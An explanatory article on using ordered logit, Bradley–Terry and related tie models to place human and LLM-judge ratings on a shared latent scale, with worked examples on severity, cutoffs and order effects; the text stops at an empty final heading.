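# Ordinal logistic models that place human and LLM judge ratings on one latent preference scale

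## Human ratings, LLM judges and the problem of comparing them

Ordinal logistic models are statistical models for data in ordered categories, such as grades from 1 to 5. Researchers who evaluate AI systems apply them to ratings from people and from *LLM judges*, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to do the same grading. The statistical model treats each rating as a coarse measurement of a continuous score that nobody observes directly. If people's scores and a judge's scores lie on one scale, an analyst can measure how the judge differs from people and correct its ratings.

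*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical researcher who asks a language model where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft during the Second World War. One response is "The areas with the least bullet holes." This is correct but leaves out the reasoning. A fuller response explains that most planes hit in those areas never came back, so nobody could count their holes, and that overlooking the missing planes is called survivorship bias. On the researcher's 1-to-10 rubric, the short response scores about 3 and the fuller one 9 or 10.

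A rater can judge these responses in either of two formats. An *absolute rating* gives one response a score on an ordered scale, such as 2 out of 5 for the short response. A *pairwise judgment* picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie or degrees of preference such as "slightly better" and "much better". Absolute ratings can need detailed scoring instructions. In BiGGen Bench, a test suite for language models that *SPRI* (2025) describes, every prompt has its own rubric explaining what earns each score from 1 to 5. Pairwise judgments need less instruction, and Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) note in *LLJ Cards* that they are popular for collecting the preferences developers use to train models to be safe. However, pairwise judgments don't show whether the better response is any good, since one of two terrible responses can still win.

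### Why judges do the rating, and what people are still needed for

The main argument for LLM judges is that they save time and money, since a judge can grade thousands of responses for very little. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes human grading as expensive and slow, while the number of evaluations keeps growing. Human grading is even slower and more expensive in specialist subjects. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each.

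People still have to rate some of the responses, because their ratings define what the judge is supposed to reproduce. A judge that tracks human ratings well on news summaries may do badly on medical advice, and Chehbouni and colleagues complain that users often rely on an old validation when they apply a judge to a new task. Correcting the judge's ratings also requires some responses that both a person and the judge have rated, because otherwise an analyst can't learn how one set of ratings maps onto the other. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, would go further and keep the human rating as the quantity of interest throughout. In that design, the judge rates every response, people rate a sample chosen with known probabilities, and the judge's ratings are used only to make the estimate of how people would have rated the rest more precise.

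### What the usual statistics measure

Suppose that a person and two judges each rate ten responses to the aircraft prompt from 1 to 5. The ratings are invented.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

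Judge 1 ranks the responses in exactly the same order as the person does, ties included, but never gives a 5. Judge 2 gives each grade as often as the person does, but gives many of those grades to different responses. The following four common statistics compare each judge with the person.

| | Person and Judge 1 | Person and Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (judge minus person) | −1.0 | 0.0 |
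| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Percent agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The difference of means reflects Judge 1's lower ratings but not Judge 2's departures, because the ups and downs cancel. It also depends on the steps between grades being equal, so that the step from 2 to 3 on a rubric is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Steps are equal on an *interval scale*, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, but grades from 1 to 5 form an *ordinal scale*, on which the numbers only give an order. If system X gets ratings of 4, 4 and 4, and system Y gets 3, 3 and 5, X has the higher mean. Relabelling the top grade as 10 keeps the grades in the same order but gives Y the higher mean.

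Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that two raters can correlate perfectly even when one consistently rates higher than the other, as with the person and Judge 1. Specialists in educational testing call such an offset *severity*, a rater's tendency to grade lower or higher than some reference. Correlations cannot detect severity "by construction", as Sunkavalli (2026) puts it in *LLM Judges as Raters*, because adding the same amount to all of one rater's ratings leaves the correlation unchanged.

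Some differences in how raters use the scale don't affect correlation, but others can lower it even when the raters agree about the order of the responses. Suppose a judge gives the same ratings as a person, except that it gives a 4 wherever the person gives a 5. The judge might order the responses just as the person does and differ only in not using the top grade, yet their Pearson correlation is 0.94 because the relationship between their ratings is no longer linear.

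Percent agreement is the share of responses that get the same grade from both raters. It counts small and large disagreements equally, and it can be high simply because one label dominates, a problem that *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) raises for safety ratings. If 90 responses in 100 are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless reaches 90% agreement without detecting any harmful ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Weighted kappa, the form most common for grades, gives partial credit when the two grades are close.

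Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, explain the values: 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. With squared differences as the measure, Judge 1 and the person have *D*ₒ = 1, since every pair of ratings is one grade apart. Two ratings drawn at random from all twenty have an average squared difference of 2.74, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.74, or 0.63. For Judge 2 the two quantities are 0.80 and 2.21, and alpha is 0.64. A version of alpha for ordinal data, which measures the distance between two grades by how many ratings lie between them, gives 0.65 and 0.66. Either way, a judge that orders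 the responses exactly as the person does and a judge that shuffles them come out the same. Dubois and colleagues make this objection to alpha in general: a low value may reflect noise or a consistent shift, and the number alone does not reveal which.

It is better to report several statistics together. The correlation and the difference of means together show that Judge 1 keeps the person's order one grade lower, but they do not explain why. One possible reason is the wording of the judge's instructions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) prints a judge prompt that reserves the 5 for responses with "no notable flaw". Under an instruction like that, Judge 1 could consider the full aircraft response exactly as good as the person does and still output a 4. Alternatively, Judge 1 might use the grades just as the person does but consider every response worse, because it penalises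 something that the person does not mind, such as the absence from all ten responses of any mention of Abraham Wald, the statistician behind the aircraft analysis.

Both explanations yield the same twenty numbers, so no statistic computed from those numbers can separate them. With further responses, some naming Wald and others not, an analyst could check whether the judge's ratings fell only where the name was missing. Pairwise judgments also help in part, because they have no top grade to avoid. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) collects both absolute ratings and pairwise judgments to separate failures of calibration (here, how grades are placed on the scale) from failures of ranking. But a judge that marked down all ten responses equally would still pick the same winners as the person, so pairwise judgments cannot settle whether Judge 1 has a lower opinion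 of the whole set.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

The models that try to separate these explanations use the probability of each grade, so they must convert a score of any size into a probability. Suppose one person in five would give the short aircraft response a 3 or higher, a probability of 0.2. The *odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −1.39. If the probability of a 3 or higher is 0.98 for the fuller response, the odds are 49 and the log-odds are about 3.89.

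Probabilities are awkward to add to, because they have to stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds have no such limits. A probability of one half corresponds to log-odds of 0, likelier events have positive log-odds, and unlikelier ones negative. The *logistic function* converts log-odds *x* back into a probability:

σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest in the middle. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, while one of 0.90 rises only to 0.96. This suits ratings well because a small improvement to a borderline response can change many raters' grades. The same improvement to an excellent response changes few, because nearly everyone already gave it a high grade.

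### A score that nobody observes

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that an analyst assumes in order to explain observations. For example, an examiner can't observe a pupil's ability in arithmetic, but can estimate it from the pattern of right and wrong answers by assuming that a single ability underlies them. Dubois and colleagues likewise treat grades as observations of an underlying continuous scale that *cutoffs* divide into categories. The short aircraft response has some position on that scale, its *latent score*, and raters tend to give it a 2 because that position lies between the cutoff for a 2 and the cutoff for a 3. The units are arbitrary, so a latent score of 1.4 is meaningful only in comparison with the cutoffs or another response's score.

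The model therefore represents the two explanations of Judge 1's ratings separately. If the judge avoids giving 5s, its top cutoff is high, and if it penalises a missing name, its latent scores are lower for responses without the name. But assuming a latent variable does not show that one exists, and software will estimate latent scores from almost any set of grades. Using the model to compare people with judges depends on two claims.

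Ordinal logistic models assume, among other things, that the rating categories are slices of a continuous score. A rubric need not work that way. Suppose the aircraft rubric gave a 3 for naming the right part of the plane and a 5 for also using the term "survivorship bias". A response that explained survivorship bias well but named the wrong part would have no clear place on the scale from 1 to 5. The grades would record which items on a checklist were present, and a rater choosing between that response and a short correct one would have to weigh a good explanation against a correct answer. If the grades are slices of one quantity, absolute ratings and pairwise judgments of the same responses should both measure it, and each should help to predict the other.

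The other claim is that human and judge ratings can be placed on the same scale. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. In their model, a shared latent score representing human preference influences both sets of ratings, and measurable features of the response, such as its length, account for where the judge departs from that score. They add that a departure is not always the judge's error, since people are biased too. The claim could fail even if the claim about slices held for each rater separately. For example, a person might grade the aircraft responses on their reasoning and a judge on their fluency. If well-reasoned responses also tend to be fluent, the two would agree closely, which is why Kim holds that high agreement does not establish that people and judges are rating the same thing. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that agreement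 among several judges is no better as evidence, because the judges may agree only because they share a blind spot.

Researchers commonly pool several people's ratings into one label by taking the mean or median. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call it an illusion that this label is the uniquely correct answer when the raters disagreed. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, argues that agreement is a property of the judge and the particular panel of people together. For example, if historians and casual readers graded the aircraft responses by different standards, a judge could share a scale with the historians but not with the readers.

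## How cutoffs turn a latent score into a rating

To test whether grades are slices of a continuous score, an analyst needs to know what pattern of grades such a score would produce. The ordered logit gives each response a latent score *Z* and treats a rater's impression of it on any one occasion as *Z* + ε. Here ε is random noise that includes everything that makes ratings of the same response vary, such as a person's tiredness or a language model's random sampling of words. The grade depends on which cutoffs the impression falls between.

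### The probability of each grade

Statisticians often number the categories from 0 to *K*, so that grades 1 to 5 become categories 0 to 4 and *K* is 4. Separating them takes *K* cutoffs, in increasing order from α₁ to α_K. The rating *Y* is at or below category *k* whenever *Z* + ε is at or below the cutoff αₖ₊₁, or in other words whenever ε is at or below αₖ₊₁ − *Z*. If the noise has the standard logistic distribution, the probability that it is at or below any number *x* is σ(*x*), the logistic function. Therefore

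*P*(*Y* ≤ *k*) = σ(αₖ₊₁ − *Z*).

Since the logistic function converts log-odds into probabilities, the log-odds of a rating at or below a category equal a cutoff minus the latent score. This is the *ordered logit*. The probability of one particular category is the probability of a rating at or below it, minus the probability of a rating at or below the category underneath:

| Category | Probability |
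|---|---|
| Lowest (0) | σ(α₁ − *Z*) |
| Middle (*k*) | σ(αₖ₊₁ − *Z*) − σ(αₖ − *Z*) |
| Highest (*K*) | 1 − σ(α_K − *Z*) |

Suppose a fairly good aircraft response has a latent score of 1, and a rater's cutoffs are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The rater gives the response a 4 when their impression of it falls between 0.5 and 2, which has probability σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. The table below gives the probabilities of the other grades, and the probabilities for a more severe rater whose cutoffs are all higher by 1.

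| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 3.66 |
| Cutoffs −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 3.00 |

The mean falls by two-thirds of a grade although the response is the same.

The construction is much older than language models. In 1957 John Aitchison and Samuel Silvey extended probit analysis, a method for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an insect survives a dose of poison, to outcomes with several ordered levels. They assumed normal noise instead of logistic. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model of 1969 used the same idea for test questions with partial credit, where the latent score is a pupil's ability. In *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (1980), McCullagh placed these models in a general regression framework and recommended the logistic version, among others, because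 its results are simple to interpret. Syiem and Velloso note in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) that logistic and normal noise usually give similar estimates and fit about equally well, so the choice between them seldom matters much.

### What the ratings cannot determine

The severe rater's five probabilities could also come from a lower latent score, since the formulas give exactly the same numbers if the cutoffs stay at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and the latent score drops from 1 to 0. A severe rater grading a good response therefore has the same rating probabilities as a lenient rater grading a mediocre one. Only the differences between the cutoffs and the latent score enter the formulas, so adding a constant to all the cutoffs and all the latent scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. This means the location of the scale is *not identified*, so no number of ratings could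 reveal it.

Analysts therefore choose a location by convention. Maia Polo and colleagues set the judge's lowest cutoff to 0. In a tutorial for psychologists, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) instead leave out the regression's usual constant term. Dubois and colleagues keep the constant but use a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values chosen beforehand, to hold the lowest cutoff close to −4.

These conventions don't change the difference between the latent scores of two responses that one rater grades with the same cutoffs. But an analyst can't use them to tell whether Judge 1 has higher cutoffs or lower latent scores than the person, because fixing either one means assuming the answer.

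The unit of the scale is also arbitrary, because doubling the latent scores, the cutoffs and the noise leaves every grade unchanged. Analysts usually set the unit by fixing the standard deviation of the noise. This is about 1.81 for standard logistic noise and 1 in the normal version of the model, so logistic estimates are roughly 1.8 times as large. Dubois and colleagues use this conversion when they suggest treating effects below 0.1 standard deviations as negligible, which means effects below about 0.18 on the log-odds scale.

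Fixing the noise can distort comparisons between raters. Suppose a person and a judge both perceive a gap of 2 between two responses, but the judge's impressions are twice as noisy. An analyst who fits the judge's ratings alone, with standard noise, will estimate a gap of 1. The estimate is smaller because the judge has lower *discrimination*, meaning that its grades respond less sharply to differences in the latent score. Bürkner and Vuorre show that the noise can differ between groups as long as the analyst fixes it for one group and measures the other groups' noise relative to that one.

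### What "one point higher" means

In the worked example, the cutoff for a 4 is 1 unit above the cutoff for a 3, and the cutoff for a 5 is another 1.5 units up. Syiem and Velloso say such uneven spacing is plausible for people because someone may move easily from a 3 to a 4 but reserve the 5 for exceptional cases. The top grade has no upper cutoff, so responses with latent scores of 4 and 8 would both nearly always get a 5.

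Because of the uneven spacing and the limit at the top, equal gains in the latent score don't produce equal gains in the average grade. With the same four cutoffs:

| Latent score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.00 | 3.66 | 4.22 | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.94 |

Dubois and colleagues warn about claims that a judge raises scores by one point, because a point can mean different things in different parts of the scale. In the table, raising all of a judge's cutoffs by 1 lowers its average grade by 0.66 for a response with a latent score of 1, but by only 0.22 for a response with a latent score of 4. An analyst who measured this drop on mediocre responses and added 0.66 to all of the judge's grades would overrate the excellent ones.

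Dubois and colleagues also fit cutoffs to simulated ratings on a 1-to-10 scale. The gaps between neighbouring cutoffs range from 0.62 near the top to 1.82 a little above the middle. They suggest that a wide gap may mean that the grades on either side differ in some important way, that the rubric lacks a grade in between, or that raters are reluctant to use part of the scale. In this case they conclude that too many responses get the same few grades, and that the researcher could add intermediate ones.

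A simpler possibility is that the sample happened to contain many responses of middling quality. Syiem and Velloso explain that when the model includes no other effects, the rating frequencies determine the cutoffs. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the lowest cutoff is the 10% point of a standard normal distribution, −1.28. If another 15% are 2s, the next cutoff is the 25% point, −0.67. Software estimates the cutoffs together with any other effects, but the principle is the same. The regression of Dubois and colleagues accounts for the rater and the language model that wrote the response, but it has no separate latent score for each response. It therefore treats differences in quality among the same language model's responses as noise, and the cutoffs partly reflect how common each level of quality was. Replacing half the responses with excellent ones could move the cutoffs even if every rater applied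 the rubric as before.

### The proportional-odds assumption

Raising the latent score by 1 raises the log-odds of a rating above any given cutoff by 1, which multiplies the odds by e. When the latent score in the worked example rises from 0 to 1, the odds of a 5 go from 0.14 to 0.37, and the odds of at least a 2 go from 7.4 to 20.1. The *proportional-odds assumption* is that a shift in the latent score multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cutoff. It becomes restrictive once the analyst adds predictors, such as response length or rater identity. Each predictor can only shift the latent score, so it must change the odds by the same factor at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

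A single severity coefficient can't describe a rater who avoids extreme grades, because it moves all the cutoffs in the same direction, while this rater's lowest cutoff is lower than other raters' and the highest is higher. Suppose the cautious rater's cutoffs are −3.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, and another rater's are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For a response with a latent score of 0, the cautious rater gives a 1 or a 5 with probability 0.03 each, compared with 0.12 each for the other rater. If the latent scores are spread symmetrically around 0, the best-fitting coefficient is 0, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the two raters grade alike.

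In the basic model of LLM judges by Dubois and colleagues, the person and the judge share one set of cutoffs and differ by a single coefficient, so the model can represent a severe judge but not one that avoids 1s and 5s. Maia Polo and colleagues give people and the judge separate cutoffs, which allows for both. Their model still assumes proportional odds for features of the response. If the judge rewarded length only when deciding between a 4 and a 5, a single coefficient for length would spread that effect over the whole scale.

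Syiem and Velloso recommend checking the proportional odds assumption with the Brant test. The test splits the scale at each cutoff (1 against 2 to 5, then 1 and 2 against 3 to 5, and so on), fits an ordinary logistic regression to each split, and checks whether the coefficients are the same across splits. With thousands of ratings, it can reject the assumption over differences too small to matter, so it also helps to compare the coefficients directly. Syiem and Velloso also suggest letting the noise vary between conditions, since unequal noise can violate proportional odds.

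Bürkner and Vuorre give an example in which a predictor's effect differs along the scale. In their data, 829 Americans said whether the government should fund stem-cell research, choosing one of four answers from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". They estimated a separate effect of religious belief for each pair of neighbouring answers. Religious liberals preferred "definitely fund" to "probably fund" more than moderates did, with a coefficient of 0.45 and a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.68. For the other two pairs, the coefficients were 0.06 and −0.12, with intervals that included zero. A model with a single coefficient would have shown a moderate shift towards funding along the whole scale, although there was evidence of a shift only between the top two answers.

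The ordered logit can also give chosen predictors a different coefficient at each cutoff, which makes it a *partial proportional-odds* model. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* describes software that fits such models and can also let the noise vary. These models can produce negative probabilities. If length had a stronger effect at the first cutoff than at the second, then for some very long or very short response the estimated chance of a 2 or lower would fall below the estimated chance of a 1, making the estimated chance of a 2 negative. Bürkner and Vuorre avoided this in the stem-cell analysis by using an *adjacent-category* model, which compares each category only with its neighbour. Rasch models, which are common in studies of raters, also have thresholds between neighbouring categories, so these thresholds are not interchangeable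 with the cutoffs of an ordered logit.

### Does it matter if analysts just average the grades?

Averaging grades is easier than fitting any of these models, but it treats ordinal data as *metric*, meaning that it assumes equal steps between grades. With the cutoffs from the worked example, this can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose that all of model A's responses have a latent score of 2, while half of model B's have a score of 0 and the other half a score of 5. Model B has the higher average latent score, 2.5 against 2, but the lower average grade, 3.97 against 4.22. Its best responses gain little from being far above the top cutoff, while its weak ones get much lower grades. Collecting more ratings would not correct the ranking and would make the analyst more confident that model A is better.

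Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call this an inversion. They show that metric methods can also detect differences that do not exist and miss ones that do, and that averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve the problem. They checked articles mentioning Likert scales ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in three psychology publications, and every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric method. The practice remains common in human-computer interaction. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference in that field and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal distances. Nearly half of those 319 were tests that researchers often choose because they seem to make fewer assumptions.

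It is less clear how often the choice changes a conclusion. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed an experiment on learning in virtual reality. The original analysis had shown no significant differences between four conditions on any of nine workload measures, whereas the ordinal models produced two, with *p*-values of 0.019 and 0.037. This is weak evidence that the original analysis missed something, because the reanalysis compared three conditions with a fourth on each measure, and 27 comparisons would yield one or two results below 0.05 by chance alone.

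In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to public leaderboards that rank language models. They argue that leaderboards routinely treat judges' ordinal scores as metric and that more data can't correct the resulting distortion. They cite Liddell and Kruschke, whose work concerned psychology articles, not LLM judges. In their simulations of 30 models, a latent-score model recovered the true ranking better than simple averages in almost all settings. The latent-score model also corrected for judges' biases, however, and the simulations don't show how much of the improvement came from treating the scores as ordinal.

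Averages of 1-to-5 grades may usually put models in the right order, which is arguably all a leaderboard needs, but *DashArena* (2026) provides little evidence for this. In this benchmark, models build interactive data dashboards, and a judge compares them in pairs. Average win rates ranked the eight models in exactly the same order as a latent-score model did, but this agreement was close to guaranteed. The standard latent-score model for pairwise judgments always ranks by win rate when every pair meets equally often, and the benchmark used 3,325 judgments out of 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs of models on 120 tasks).

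Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, offer a better argument for averages. They study judges that accept or reject items presented in a batch. Their model is an ordered logit with a single cutoff, plus adjustments for the judge's earlier decisions. A higher latent score always means a higher chance of acceptance. So in ranking, which they call "the forgiving case", the item with the highest average will be the best one if the judge rates each item many times in random order and the gap to the runner-up is large enough.

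Average ratings are more likely to mislead when comparing groups of items. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average latent score, −0.5, but with standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11. A test with a nominal 5% error rate, applied to the average ratings, wrongly found a difference in 18% of runs when the judge rated every item 30 times, and in 55% when it rated every item 150 times. The standard test based on the latent-score model had an error rate between 3.8% and 5.5%. The more varied group had the higher average rating here, whereas the more varied model B had the lower one in the example above, because the curve relating the latent score to the average rating bends upwards at low scores and flattens out at high ones.

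A typical leaderboard averages each model's grades over many responses, so it is more like comparing groups than ranking single items. But Li and Ding's case is extreme, with no true difference between the groups and one group more than ten times as spread out as the other. When they gave the groups equal spread and a real difference of 0.4, comparing averages identified the right group in at least 99.8% of runs. Averages are therefore fairly safe for comparing models that differ clearly in quality and are about equally consistent, but risky when the models are close and one is more erratic.

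All of these results assume that the average latent score is the right measure of quality, which is open to dispute. Someone who has to answer for every response might reasonably prefer model A, which never gives a weak one. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) makes a broader objection in the context of factor analysis, a method for finding the latent variables behind questionnaire answers. It argues that simulations can't show ordinal models to be superior, because whoever designs the simulation decides which model is true. It accepts that equal distances between grades are nearly always implausible, but argues that distances estimated purely from grade frequencies are just as implausible. It concludes that treating items with three to six categories as either ordinal or continuous is defensible.

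The objection is strongest when each response has only one rating, because the cutoffs then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise. It is weaker when several people rate each response, or when an analyst samples the judge's rating many times. With five grades, each response then has five frequencies of its own, and the ordered logit has to reproduce them all by changing only that response's latent score while the cutoffs stay fixed. If the ratings don't come from dividing a single quantity into grades, the model could easily fail to fit those frequencies.

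## How the same model represents pairwise preferences and ties

An ordered logit needs ordered categories, and a pairwise judgment supplies them: A is better, the responses tie, or B is better. Only the latent score has to change. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the model uses the difference

*d* = *s*(B) − *s*(A),

where *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the latent scores of the two responses. The rater's impression is then *d* + ε, and cutoffs divide it into judgments just as they divide it into grades.

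### From two outcomes to three

If the rater has to pick a winner, there are two categories and one cutoff. With the cutoff at zero, the rater picks A whenever the impression is negative, so A wins with probability σ(−*d*). If π is e raised to the power of a response's latent score, this becomes

*P*(A wins) = π_A/(π_A + π_B).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, the standard model for comparisons without ties. If B's latent score is 0.8 higher than A's, the rater picks B with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69.

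A tie option adds a second cutoff. Suppose the rater calls a tie whenever the impression lies between −*c* and *c*. With *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Judgment | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | σ(−*c* − *d*) | 0.21 |
| Tie | σ(*c* − *d*) − σ(−*c* − *d*) | 0.21 |
| B wins | 1 − σ(*c* − *d*) | 0.57 |

Rao and Kupper published this model of ties in 1967, in a different notation. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it to rank language models and gives the probability that B wins as π_B/(π_B + κπ_A). Setting κ = e^*c* turns this into the formula in the table. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Rao and Kupper reasoned that people may have no real preference when they can't perceive a small difference. The cutoff *c* therefore measures how large a difference has to seem before the rater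 picks a winner. If *c* is 0, the model allows no ties and reduces to Bradley–Terry.

### Degrees of preference

In some comparisons, raters also say how much better the winner is. A five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", needs four cutoffs. If the rater in the example has cutoffs at ±2 as well as ±0.5, the five probabilities are 0.06, 0.16, 0.21, 0.34 and 0.23. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) derived such models from the assumption that each option's value to a rater varies randomly.

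Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted the model to an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-point scale. The estimated cutoffs were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so the secretaries needed only a small difference to express a mild preference but a large one for a strong preference. The best ribbon's latent score was 1.94 above the worst's. For that pair, the model predicted that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries would strongly prefer the better ribbon and 11.0 would moderately prefer it. The actual numbers were 12 and 13.

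The ribbon data test the assumption that judgments depend on differences between latent scores. Five ribbons make ten pairs, and with seven possible answers per pair, the data contain 60 frequencies that could vary freely. The model fits them with seven free parameters, namely four latent scores (the fifth follows from setting their average to zero) and three cutoffs. Its misfit statistic was 49.8, compared with an average of about 53 for a correct model. But the test is weak because many of the counts are small. Agresti also points out that the same 30 people judged every pair, while the standard fitting method treats all the judgments as independent.

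### Davidson's version of ties

Agresti obtained an equally good fit from an adjacent-category model. With three categories, this is the model of ties that Davidson proposed in 1970. The probabilities of a win by A, a win by B and a tie are proportional to π_A, π_B and ν√(π_Aπ_B), where a larger ν makes ties more common.

Davidson wanted the odds of B winning against A winning to equal π_B/π_A whether or not ties are possible. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) describes this as preserving Luce's axiom. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't preserve it. In the example, a latent difference of 0.8 should give odds of e^0.8, or 2.2, but their model gives 0.57/0.21, or 2.7.

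The choice between Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's matters when an analyst discards ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining judgments. If Davidson's model is right, discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort the estimated differences between responses. If Rao and Kupper's is right, it also exaggerates those differences, so the gap of 0.8 is estimated as 0.99. For closely matched responses, the exaggeration factor is approximately one plus the proportion of ties. A person who often calls ties and an LLM judge that rarely does could therefore have the same latent scores but appear to differ in how widely they spread the responses.

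A common alternative to discarding ties is to count each one as half a win for each side. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks the competitors in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting ties as half-wins therefore gives the same ranking as the model in that case, but not the size of the gaps between competitors.

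Both models assume that one parameter describes ties for every pair. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found this too simple for comparing chatbots and let the parameter vary by pair. Because a separate parameter for every pair could overfit, the framework also offers a reduced version that calculates each pair's parameter from contributions by the two chatbots.

Such variation may arise because people call ties for different reasons. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, lets them say that both responses are bad. That answer is partly an absolute rating, which a model based only on differences cannot represent. Maia Polo and colleagues merge it with ordinary ties, which keeps the model simple but discards the comparison's only information about the responses' overall quality.

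### When the order of the responses matters

The cutoffs so far have been symmetric about zero, as they must be if the order of presentation is irrelevant. Let *d* now be the second response's latent score minus the first's, and let α₁ and α₂ be the lower and upper cutoffs. The first response wins with probability σ(α₁ − *d*). If the responses swap places, the difference becomes −*d*, and the same response wins from second position with probability 1 − σ(α₂ + *d*), which equals σ(−α₂ − *d*). The two probabilities match for every *d* only if α₁ = −α₂. By the same argument, each pair of opposite cutoffs on a five-point scale must be symmetric, and the single cutoff must be zero when there is no tie option.

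A rater who favours the first response behaves as if that response had a bonus *b*. This moves both cutoffs by the same amount. With *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, the cutoffs on the original scale, where *d* is *s*(B) − *s*(A), are 0 and 1 when A comes first and −1 and 0 when B does. For the pair with *d* = 0.8:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| B comes first | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

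Ties are more common when A, the weaker response, comes first, because the bonus for coming first makes the pair look closer. The tie rate therefore also contains information about the order effect.

If the rater always sees A first, the model can estimate only *d* − *b* = 0.3, and more data cannot separate the true difference *d* from the order effect *b*. Showing the pair in both orders gives two values, 0.3 and 1.3. Their average is the true difference, 0.8, and half the gap between them is the order effect, 0.5.

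*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to LLM judges, with a separate order effect for each judge. It proves that estimating these effects doesn't strictly require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, always seeing the first-named response first. The true differences add up to zero around the loop, so the three log-odds of the first response winning add up to three times the order effect. But if an evaluator compares every system only with one baseline, and always shows the baseline first, there is no loop, and the order effect can't be distinguished from a better or worse baseline.

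Many evaluators run the judge in both orders and average the results. Cai and colleagues show that averaging ranks any two responses correctly under their model but understates the gap between them. For a judge with a strong order effect of 2 and three responses with latent scores of 0, 2 and 4, the averaged probabilities give log-odds of 1.05 for each neighbouring pair and 2.74 for the outer pair. No set of latent scores can reproduce these numbers, because the two neighbouring gaps would have to add up to the outer gap, and they add up to only 2.10. When the order effect is small, averaging shrinks the scale almost uniformly, which would be harmless for rankings but would distort comparisons between the judge's scale and a person's.

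### What DIAL found

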